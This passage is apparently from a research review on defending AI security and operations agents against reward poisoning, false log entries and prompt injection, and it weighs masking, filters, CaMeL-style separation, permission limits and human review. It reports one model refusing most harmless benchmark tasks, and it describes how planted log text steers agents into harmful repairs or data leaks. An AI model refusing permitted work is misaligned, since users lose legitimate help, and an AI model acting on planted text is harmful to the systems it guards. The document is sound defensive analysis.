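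Simulators offer the cleanest version of this idea, because the software has a record of which simulated machines are infected. Bates and colleagues compare defenders with a score that relies on this hidden information. They warn that it isn't available on a real network, where the defender sees only part of what happens and attackers interfere. Rewards from a simulator are also only as trustworthy as the simulator. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example of where reward poisoning could happen.

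### Freezing the policy or learning in service

A frozen policy has no live rewards to poison, but false observations can still fool it and it can't adapt to new methods of attack. Continued learning may not fully solve the problem of adapting. Bates and colleagues varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first in each step, and in one version the order was unpredictable. Some conditions were hard to learn even though the defenders were trained and tested under the same ones. When the order was unpredictable instead of the attacker always moving first, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 4.50 for the best type of defender and from 5.65 to 13.24 for the worst affected.

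A compromise is to freeze the deployed policy, save its experience, train a new version offline and test it before release. A poisoned reward then can't change the agent's behavior immediately, so the owner has time to look for suspicious records, replay old incidents and go back to the previous version.

Delaying training doesn't remove poisoned data. *COPA* (2022) cites a proof that, in linear Markov decision processes, learning from stored data is harder to protect from poisoning than learning online. One likely reason is that an online learner can retry an action and collect new evidence, while an offline learner has only the stored data. This result is about algorithms, so it doesn't account for the chance that a person notices something odd or adds trusted records.

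The test before release also has to catch targeted attacks, which barely change the average score. If it uses outcomes from the same compromised logs as the training, the poisoned version may score higher than the old one.

Certified methods try to cover attacks that the testers haven't thought of. *COPA* certifies policies that an agent learns from stored data, generally by training many policies on separate parts of the data and combining their decisions. Suppose that for one alert, 35 of 50 policies choose to isolate the machine and 15 choose to wait. Each poisoned sequence of events belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker who poisoned nine sequences could reduce the majority to 26 against 24 but could not reverse it.

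*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers two guarantees for a given amount of poisoning. The first sets a minimum for the policy's expected total reward, and the second ensures that its action in a particular situation stays the same. An owner could refuse any update whose guaranteed minimum was too low, or require the second guarantee for the most destructive actions. But someone still has to guess how much data an attacker might have poisoned. A certified policy can also be bad, because the certificate shows only that limited poisoning would not change it much.

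Freezing the agent's learning between tested updates looks like the better default for an agent that can disconnect servers, because a bad update must pass a test before it can do damage. Continuous learning is easier to justify when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. This judgment is based on how the attacks work, since none of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same network defender.

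### Simpler rewards for network defenders

Designers also choose what the reward measures. Most cyber gyms use dense rewards, which give the agent feedback at nearly every step through penalties for infected machines and for actions with significant drawbacks. A sparse reward gives feedback only when a particular condition holds, such as when no machine on the network is infected.

Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions in two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE (a faster version of CAGE 2). The Yawning Titan networks had between 2 and 50 machines in a line, and the defender could scan, restore a machine or place a decoy. The researchers trained 25 defenders for each setup and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step, so lower is better.

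| Reward | Rule in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | The same, and −1 if all are compromised | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | Only the −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | Not tested | Not tested |
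| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The MiniCAGE rules differed slightly. The positive reward also required the attacker to be confined to the least important part of the network, and the penalty applied when the attacker disrupted the main operational server. The complex dense reward was the simulator's standard one.

The two rewards with a positive part did best on average in both simulators. On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained with each of these rewards found the best possible policy, and none of those trained with dense rewards did. The sparse negative reward failed because as a defender improves, it sees fewer disasters and so has less to learn from.

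Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, partly because they found them less risky, but the MiniCAGE results are more mixed. The standard dense reward had the best results in the worst 5% of cases. Defenders trained with it let the attacker disrupt the main server 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 for sparse positive rewards and 2.56 for sparse positive-negative rewards. But sparse positive defenders did much better at keeping attackers from gaining high-level access to the more important machines.

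Sparse rewards also had mixed effects on how often defenders restored machines. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained with sparse rewards did so less often than those trained with the standard reward, even though the sparse rewards did not penalize restoring. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, defenders trained with either of the sparse rewards that have a positive part restored a machine at all 100 steps. Defenders trained with the two dense rewards made 88 and 81 restorations, and those trained with the sparse negative reward made 68. Constant restoring would be a serious drawback in a real company, given how much damage the defenders on the Swedish range did with their own actions.

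The study tested ordinary misalignment, with no falsified rewards or observations, so it doesn't show that sparse rewards are harder to poison. A simple reward rule has fewer weights for designers to get wrong and is easier to audit, but it depends more on each piece of evidence.

If an intruder makes one machine always report itself infected, the network never looks clean, so the sparse positive rule gives the defender 0 at every step and it has nothing to learn from. The dense negative rule subtracts 1 from every step because of the false report, but better actions still score higher than worse ones. The sparse rule is harder to corrupt when the intruder wants to hide, because its reward stays at 0 until every infection is concealed, while the dense reward improves a little with each one.

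Ordinary false alarms could also keep the defender from getting rewards. If each machine has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, a clean network of 50 machines looks clean about 61% of the time. With 1,000 machines, it looks clean about 0.004% of the time, so the defender would almost never get a reward. Bates and colleagues say that sparse rewards work only if the agent encounters them often enough during training, and that how far the approach will scale on real networks is still unclear.

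## Which limits still hold once an agent is misled?

When an agent treats a false log entry as true, the limits that still hold are those that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as withheld permissions, a rule that refuses certain commands, or a cap on how many machines the agent can disconnect. Better rewards don't help in this case. The external limits apply whether or not the agent has been misled, so they also block correct actions.

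Other measures try to keep false evidence from misleading the agent. They remove outsiders' text, filter it, or keep it away from the part of the system that makes plans. These measures have been tested more thoroughly, but they do nothing about an attack that gets past them.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to counter their own attack on AIOps agents. It replaces every piece of text it has identified as something an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious.

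This assumes that a program produces a limited range of log messages, which its owner can list in advance. It also assumes that the messages have a regular structure, so software can find the part that a visitor controls, and that this part rarely helps anyone diagnose a fault.

AIOpsShield learns the structure before the agent goes into service:

1. A crawler lists the website's pages, forms and other entry points. The owner can add any that it missed.
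2. A program sends each entry point requests designed to cause errors, with a unique marker word wherever a visitor could put text.
3. AIOpsShield searches all the resulting logs, measurements and request traces for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write to.
4. For each type of record with such a field, a language model writes a pattern that splits the record into named parts. AIOpsShield marks the outsider's part as untrusted.

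A pattern that recognized only the marker word would be useless against real attacks. AIOpsShield therefore shows the model five copies of the record, each with different random characters in place of the marker, and sends the pattern back for correction unless it fits all five. Records in a strict format such as JSON don't need a pattern from the model, because ordinary code can work out their structure.

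Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks everything the agent reads against these patterns and replaces the untrusted parts with neutral names. If an attacker enters a false diagnosis in place of a username, and the log records that this "user" is not registered, the agent sees only "User#12 is not registered". It still gets the time, the error code and the name of the program that failed. The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can tell whether 300 failed logins involved one username or 300. Human operators can still read the original log.

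Setup produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the booking site and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, none succeeded, compared with 90% without protection.

That is an excellent result, but the test favored AIOpsShield. Its setup used the same crawler and request generator as the attack, so the attack would have missed any entry point that the setup missed. An attacker with better tools might find a field that AIOpsShield doesn't cover. Pasquini and colleagues reply that owners have the advantage because they can read their own source code. That is true of careful owners, but they would also have to repeat the setup whenever an update added new log messages. The researchers recommend checking the patterns by hand and acknowledge that AIOpsShield may fail on telemetry with no regular structure. It also can't stop an attacker who reaches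 the agent some other way, such as through a malicious tool.

### When the missing text matters

Masking had almost no effect on the agent's normal performance in the one test of it. On the same 12 tasks with genuine faults, Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The test wasn't very demanding, though. In five of the 12 tasks, the agent failed every run even with the full text, so masking couldn't have lowered its score. Those five included the fault-analysis tasks, where a missing detail would probably matter most. The faults were also in the system's own setup, such as a wrong network port, so visitors' text was unlikely to contain clues about them.

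Other faults depend on what a visitor typed. If a shop's checkout crashes only for customers with an apostrophe in their name, the agent will see that the checkout failed for "Name#31" and "Name#58" but cannot tell that both names contain an apostrophe.

Masking text may remove a security agent's main evidence. An analyst can recognize an attempted break-in from a database command in a web address, but masking might replace that address with "URL#7", the same kind of label a harmless page would get. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating intrusions, requires the final report to quote an attacker's text word for word, because suppressing evidence is also a failure. It suggests shortening outsiders' text, neutralizing special characters and labeling the text as data, but leaves testing these changes for later.

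As a compromise, a fixed program could examine the original text and give the agent only a label, such as "contains a database command". The agent would still get the most useful fact without reading the attacker's words. An attacker could still trigger a false label, but couldn't use it to recommend a repair.

Masking also does not hide real events. Enriquez got Defender to disable accounts by staging suspicious behavior, without needing persuasive text. An agent behind AIOpsShield would still receive the same failed logins and scans.

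### Filters that look for malicious text

General filters did far worse on the same false explanations. Pasquini and colleagues tested Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel, a research system trained partly against simulated attackers that adapt. Each filter checked every line the agent received. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the false explanations, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of them flagged harmless text, so a stricter setting might have caught more but raised some false alarms. Commercial filters also missed nearly everything in LogJack.

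*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested detection of 200 attack texts hidden in realistic log entries. A fairly small language model recognized 25% of them by itself. With NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that adds separate checks before and after the model's main call, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

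The two results are compatible because the tests used very different texts. The 200 texts used to test the NeMo filter all came from public collections of harmful requests to chatbots, some of them disguised with encoding or look-alike letters. Such requests look out of place in a server log, but a false diagnosis followed by a sensible-sounding repair looks normal there. Nobody tested the filter on that kind of text.

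The filter also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, mainly because harmless text needs three model calls one after another. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that investigates a few incidents an hour, but not for one that must check every log line before acting. Using a smaller model to decide which requests needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58%.

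Koutidis and colleagues used a fixed set of texts, but real attackers can change theirs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

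### Keeping outsiders' text away from the plan

A developer can limit what text from outsiders can make an agent do, instead of relying on the agent to recognize bad text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this principle, in which it should be impossible for untrusted input, once an agent has read it, to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to approach this.

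| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside data | Change the details of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
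| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text. Another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

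The action selector is the safest design but the least useful to a defender, because an agent that never sees the results of its actions can't investigate anything. Plan-then-execute lets the agent do more, but even a short plan can be dangerous. In one case study, a file-organizing assistant commits in advance to just two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Text inside a file could still lead it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public drive.

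Map-reduce would suit a security team that wants a verdict on each alert, because text in one alert couldn't affect the verdicts on the others. But an attacker could still use that text to hide the activity behind its own alert. In Pandey and Bhujang's similar test with fixed answers, false claims of authority still hid a third of the attacks.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the trade-offs through case studies but do not measure them. The best measurements are for CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a code-then-execute system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads outside data and fills in the program's variables, whose values the planning model never sees. Each variable has tags that record where its value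 came from and who may read it. The software that runs the program can use these tags to refuse, for example, to email private data to a stranger.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five models and 949 attacked tasks for each model. The tasks involved office work, banking, Slack messages and travel.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
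|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded even though each agent ran CaMeL worked the same way. One agent treated some text as untrusted data, but then put it into a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its instructions. In one demonstration, the text was in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both behaved correctly, but the agent that sent messages also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately and refusing to run a program that mixes them.

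When a security team uses several agents, protecting each one separately isn't enough if a triage agent summarizes a hostile log and a response agent treats the summary as instructions.

The security results are less informative about the newest models, which resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL. Fable 5's low attack success rate is also hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The attacks were also fixed in advance, although CaMeL's protection comes from its structure and shouldn't depend on recognizing particular wording.

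CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a different benchmark, which tests multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models the loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one point to that loss. This is partly because the planning model has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add descriptions of every tool's output before the agents performed reasonably well.

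### Why a safe plan can still reach the wrong conclusion

CaMeL limits which steps an agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence the agent acts on is true. Suppose the planning model writes a program that checks a server's logs and isolates the server if they show an infection. A false log entry can't add a new step, but it can make the program choose isolation. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of the guarantee, though it may be all an attacker needs against a security agent.

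CaMeL's tags could help enforce a policy forbidding any disruptive action that depends on text an outsider could write. But much of a security agent's evidence comes from outsiders, so a strict version would stop the agent from responding to many real attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies, so their figures don't measure how much one would limit an agent.

Investigations are also hard to plan in advance because the next step usually depends on what the last log revealed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks where untrusted data determines the steps as a fundamental limitation of such designs. Pasquini and colleagues similarly object that defenses based on policies or expected behavior are hard to apply to incident response because it is so open-ended. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that its own, comparable protections had to be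 looser for some kinds of task, and that CaMeL's defenses have gaps.

Separation therefore protects well against planted orders but poorly against planted evidence. It would help most with the parts of security work that have predictable steps, such as collecting the same six facts about every suspicious email.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that investigates suspicious emails doesn't need permission to install software, and if it lacks that permission, a false log entry can't make it install any.

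Limits on which tools an agent can use are often too broad. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three could restrict an agent's tools, but by default none checked the values in each call. An agent with permission to isolate a laptop could therefore use the same tool to isolate the payroll server.

Koutidis and colleagues built finer limits into a security-response system, and theirs is the closest test of such limits on a defensive agent. The language model can't write commands. It can only supply a target and choose from a short list of actions: blocking an address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, and running a prepared script. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right form, builds the command from a template, and checks that it uses an approved program and contains no suspicious characters. The system also limits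 how many actions it takes per cycle and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

In a live exercise with three attack sequences, the model sometimes chose an imprecise target or drifted to the wrong kind of action. The checks caught both kinds of mistake before any command reached a machine. Koutidis and colleagues also credit the checks with preventing attacks that aim the agent at a harmless machine. That claim seems overstated, because a format check can confirm that something is an internet address but not that it belongs to an attacker. A well-formed request to block the company's payment provider would pass unless another rule protected that address.

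A list of assets that the agent may never touch would supply that rule. It might include the payment provider, the login server and the backups. But an intruder who takes over a machine on the list gains a place where the agent can't act, much like the exploring attacker's starting point on the Swedish practice network. Machines on the list therefore need closer monitoring by other means.

Caps limit the total damage if the owner counts the right thing. Suppose an agent may isolate five machines an hour. If someone deceives it on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, it could isolate 300 machines. A second cap could allow no more than 20 machines to be isolated at once. Automatic expiry, which Defender uses for its isolations, would eventually reconnect the machines, though a persistent attacker could trigger the isolation again.

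The same cap slows the response to a real outbreak. If a worm infects 40 machines in ten minutes, the agent can isolate five of them before it has to wait. An attacker could also use up the cap by staging suspicious behavior on five unimportant laptops just before breaking into a sixth machine. And a simple count treats a receptionist's laptop and the main database as equals, so it would make more sense to weight each machine by how much the business depends on it.

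### Actions that the owner can undo

Actions that the owner can reverse make mistakes cheaper, so quarantine is usually a better first step than deletion.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security-operations agent, lets the agent take only reversible actions on its own, such as ending a login session. A person must approve wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent must write a script that reverses each action it proposes, and the system first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network. This trial is meant to catch disasters such as quarantining the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find each other by name.

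Several other designs use similar ideas. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats an AI's repair as untrusted code, which must run in a copy of the system and pass checks on how far damage could spread and how reliably the owner could undo the repair. *AgentSOC* (2026) starts with a dry run and sends actions with a high expected impact to analysts. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) lets the software gather more evidence, call for help or do nothing instead of always choosing a repair.

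An undo feature needs a trustworthy signal that something has gone wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that saves a checkpoint before each repair, then keeps or reverses the repair based on a score of the problem's severity. An attacker who stopped causing errors once the harmful repair was in place would improve that score, so the system would keep the repair.

The agent may also remain misled after the machines are restored. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a system abandoned a series of steps and removed them from the model's text, but left the model's working data on the server. In 25 of 63 cases, that data still changed a later decision that was supposed to be protected. An agent that has undone a bad repair could therefore make the same repair again unless the owner clears the false evidence from the agent's memory.

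Most of these limits are standard computer security advice, but no published experiment seems to deliberately mislead a defensive agent and measure how much damage a protected list, a cap on isolations or a reversal script prevents. AIOpsShield's tests used agents that keep websites running, and CaMeL's used general office and professional work. The Swedish practice network would be a good place to start, because the learning agents there did most of the damage through their own actions. Researchers could add a cap, plant false alerts and see whether the agents then did better than doing nothing.

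### One false log entry, layer by layer

Suppose an attacker floods an online shop with junk requests. Their text blames the resulting errors on a compatibility problem and recommends going back to MySQL 5.5, an old version of the shop's database software. Pasquini and colleagues use this example because that version has a known security hole. The agent reads the text in the log and treats it as true.

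| Layer | Does it stop the downgrade? | Legitimate response it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious text | Probably not | Few, since the filters raised no false alarms in the AIOps tests |
| AIOpsShield | Yes, if its setup found the field that carries the text | Diagnosis of a fault that a visitor's input really caused |
| Separate planning and reading models | Only if the plan has no step that can change software, or a policy rejects repairs based on outsiders' text | Repairs that depend on what the logs show |
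| No permission to change software | Yes | Urgent security updates |
| Rule against versions with known holes | Yes | Going back to the previous version after a faulty update |
| List of protected assets | Yes, if the database is on it | Isolating the database during a real break-in |
| Cap on the number of machines | No, because the attacker needs only one | Containing a fast-moving worm |
| Trial on a copy of the system | Only if the trial includes a security scan, since the old version may run perfectly well | Every repair, for as long as the trial takes |
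| Reversible actions only | No, because reinstalling the newer version would reverse it | Deleting malware or destroying a stolen credential |
| Checkpoint and undo | No, but it shortens the exposure once someone notices | Little, apart from the time to save the checkpoint |

Only the first two rows have direct support from tests of this kind of attack. The others follow from how each measure works.

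The reversible-actions rule fails here because a downgrade is easy to undo, but its consequences may not be. If the attacker copies the customer records during the hour the old version is running, reinstalling the new one doesn't undo the theft. Rules about reversibility need to cover what someone else could do before the action is undone.

Refusing software versions with known vulnerabilities is probably the most worthwhile of these measures, because it takes little computation and a persuasive log entry can't override it. But it covers only one of the three harmful repairs in the AIOps trials. The attacker could instead recommend a new source of software or a weaker security setting. Limiting the agent to a short list of permitted changes is safer than maintaining a growing list of forbidden ones.

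The rule causes harm when a downgrade is the right fix. If a security update to the database breaks the checkout at three in the morning, returning to yesterday's version would fix the shop within minutes. But that version has the security hole that the update closed, so the rule blocks it and the shop stays offline until an engineer can step in. The owner could add an exception for the version that was running the day before, but an attacker who struck just after a security update could use that exception to bring back the hole.

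## What does human review add?

Human review protects against a misled agent only if the reviewer notices the mistake. In one large test of people supervising a coding agent, reviewers caught about one dangerous command in seven. Review seems to work better when people have few decisions to make and can check each one against evidence that the agent didn't supply. Reviewing decisions also takes time, which is the main argument for letting security agents act alone.

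### Why let a defender act alone?

Attackers' work is easier to speed up than defenders', according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by US experts. AI can reduce the steps needed to find flaws and write code that exploits them, but checking alerts and coordinating a response across several teams is harder to shorten. The experts forecast autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders can't effectively handle, so they consider AI-enabled defense increasingly important. They add that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behavior.

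The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. The model struggled against a hardened network with active defenses. This is a good argument for active defense, but it doesn't settle whether the defender needs to be allowed to act without human approval.

The other problem is the number of alerts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that overwhelmed analysts can often investigate only a limited number of them. On the Swedish practice network, which had only 37 machines, ordinary detection rules produced roughly eight false alerts of each type in two hours. If an analyst needed ten minutes per alert, two types would take about 160 minutes, longer than the two hours in which they arrived. Better filtering helps, but *AI-Driven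 Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, treats analysts' attention as a limit that filtering can't fully remove.

These arguments are strongest for quick containment, such as cutting off a laptop before an intruder moves on. They are much weaker for changing a database version or deleting files, because those actions rarely have to happen within seconds.

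### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of the AI industry, advised in July 2026 against using AI agents in cyber defense, national security and critical infrastructure. It argues mainly that language models can't reliably separate untrusted data from instructions, and that developers can't fix this in the model. To demonstrate the danger, its researchers got agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run harmful code while the agents were checking other people's software for security problems.

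AI Now argues that human review isn't a solution either, because people under time pressure may trust the agent too much or tire of its requests, and so can't intervene meaningfully. The demonstration didn't test this, because the agents ran in modes that approve low-risk commands automatically.

The researchers informed both companies, but neither seems to have replied to AI Now directly. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* says that neither had answered its request for comment by publication. In August, both companies signed a letter urging faster use of AI for defense. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's argument that AI gives defenders new ways to fix "weaknesses that have accumulated for years".

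Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also published in August, comes closest to a technical answer. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier checks the coding agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 planted-text scenarios, each run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

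That doesn't refute AI Now, whose attack had worked on one of the same models in the same mode, on a slightly older version of the software. Trajectory Labs also used attacks tuned to an earlier model, and even without the classifier only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the test is weak evidence of what automatic approval adds. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

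Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees with AI Now about the weakness but disagrees about the remedy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames the weakness on a common setup that gives one agent untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems. Separating the three would still allow AI to be used in defense.

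Mahammadli's remedy, like CaMeL, would help more against planted instructions than against false evidence. AI Now advises against agents that read untrusted data, even if their output only informs security decisions. This very demanding standard would rule out an assistant that summarizes alerts. Older automatic defenses would fail a similar standard, since strangers could make DenyHosts ban innocent addresses and make Defender delete databases.

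### What governments advise

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a US executive order of June 2, encourages the use of AI in cyber defense but sets no rule on when a person must approve an agent's actions. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, expand federal services that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools and make such tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

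A month earlier, CISA had helped write much more cautious advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that:

- a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records
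- the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and never the agent
- requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them
- the agent stop and ask for help when it is uncertain

The order and the guidance are compatible, because a tool can use AI without acting alone. But isolating a company's server is not a low-risk task, so an owner who followed the guidance strictly would not use agents for much of the work that vendors sell them to do.

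### How often do reviewers catch a bad action?

The best measurement of what human review adds comes from coding. Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

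Human review would have added little to the classifier here. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. If the two made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16. Perhaps the classifier missed the less obvious commands, which people also find harder to catch.

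Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't security analysts or working on projects they cared about. Someone responsible for a hospital's network might review commands much more carefully. But that person might also face far more requests, and the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An attacker who can set off alerts at will could tire a reviewer before the harmful request arrives.

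Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That would be the right rate if 97% of the requests were harmless, so it doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read when they get one substantial question instead of dozens of small ones. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

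Automation bias is trusting a machine's output too much while discounting evidence against it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgment because of wrong advice from the AI. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse.

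The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labeling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

Researchers have interviewed security analysts, but apparently no one has published a measurement of how often analysts approve a harmful action that a misled agent recommends. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centers at 17 organizations. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting and analyzing incidents. As interviewees hand over more work to the models, they worry less about false alarms and more about real attacks that everyone misses because they trusted the model. They also described competitive pressure to adopt the models anyway.

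The human operators on the Swedish network outperformed the learning agents, but they were making their own decisions, which is a different task from approving someone else's.

### When the reviewer sees the same false evidence

A plausible false repair can also persuade a human reviewer. In the attack on AIOps agents, the agent's report combined the attacker's explanation with accurate details about the server. A reviewer who checked the log would find the same explanation there and might take it as confirmation.

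Asking the agent to explain itself may increase reviewers' over-reliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found explanations can have this effect, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

Both findings suggest changes to the approval screen. For the database downgrade, the screen could show that the only support for the repair is text from an anonymous visitor's web request. An engineer could read that notice in seconds. Or the engineer could first see only the alert and a list of recent changes, and say what they would do before seeing the agent's repair. Few engineers would think of installing an old database version with a known security hole. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on a security team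 using planted evidence.

A reviewer adds most by using information from outside the telemetry. They can phone the laptop's owner, or they may know that a colleague scheduled noisy maintenance for that evening. An attacker who can only write text into a log can't change what the owner says.

Requiring human approval for the agent's actions doesn't catch attacks that the agent wrongly dismisses, because a dismissal usually produces no approval request. The owner could have analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If they recheck 5%, and the agent has closed all ten alerts from an intrusion, they have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one of the ten, though they still have to recognize the attack.

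### Which actions should wait?

Forbidding all repairs stopped most planted commands in LogJack, but it also ruled out automatic repair. Owners who want to keep some automatic action can use a reviewer in three main ways.

| Scheme | Where it fits | How it fails when the agent is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | A few actions a day, with time to spare | Reviewers tire, and real attacks spread while requests wait |
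| Action first, review soon afterwards | Actions that do little harm before someone reverses them | The harm may be immediate, or nobody may look in time |
| Approval only for irreversible or wide-reaching actions | Frequent small actions and occasional drastic ones | Many small actions can add up to a drastic one |

The last scheme makes the best use of people's attention and is close to the approach of the six agencies, which recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The sorting has to depend on the target as well as the command.

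### One laptop and one hospital server

A simple model shows why the two deserve different treatment. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, W the cost of a wrong action until someone reverses it, and D the expected extra damage from waiting if the attack is real. Let r be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer always approves correct actions, the expected costs are:

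- acting at once: (1 − p) · W
- waiting for approval: p · D + (1 − p) · (1 − r) · W

The figures below are invented for illustration. Mistakenly isolating the laptop interrupts an employee's work for an hour, while shutting down the server in error takes patient records offline.

| | Laptop | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alert is real (p) | 10% | 50% |
| Cost of a wrong action (W) | $100 | $500,000 |
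| Cost of waiting if the attack is real (D) | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $90 | $250,000 |
| Expected cost with a perfect reviewer | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost with a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $1,078 | $316,000 |

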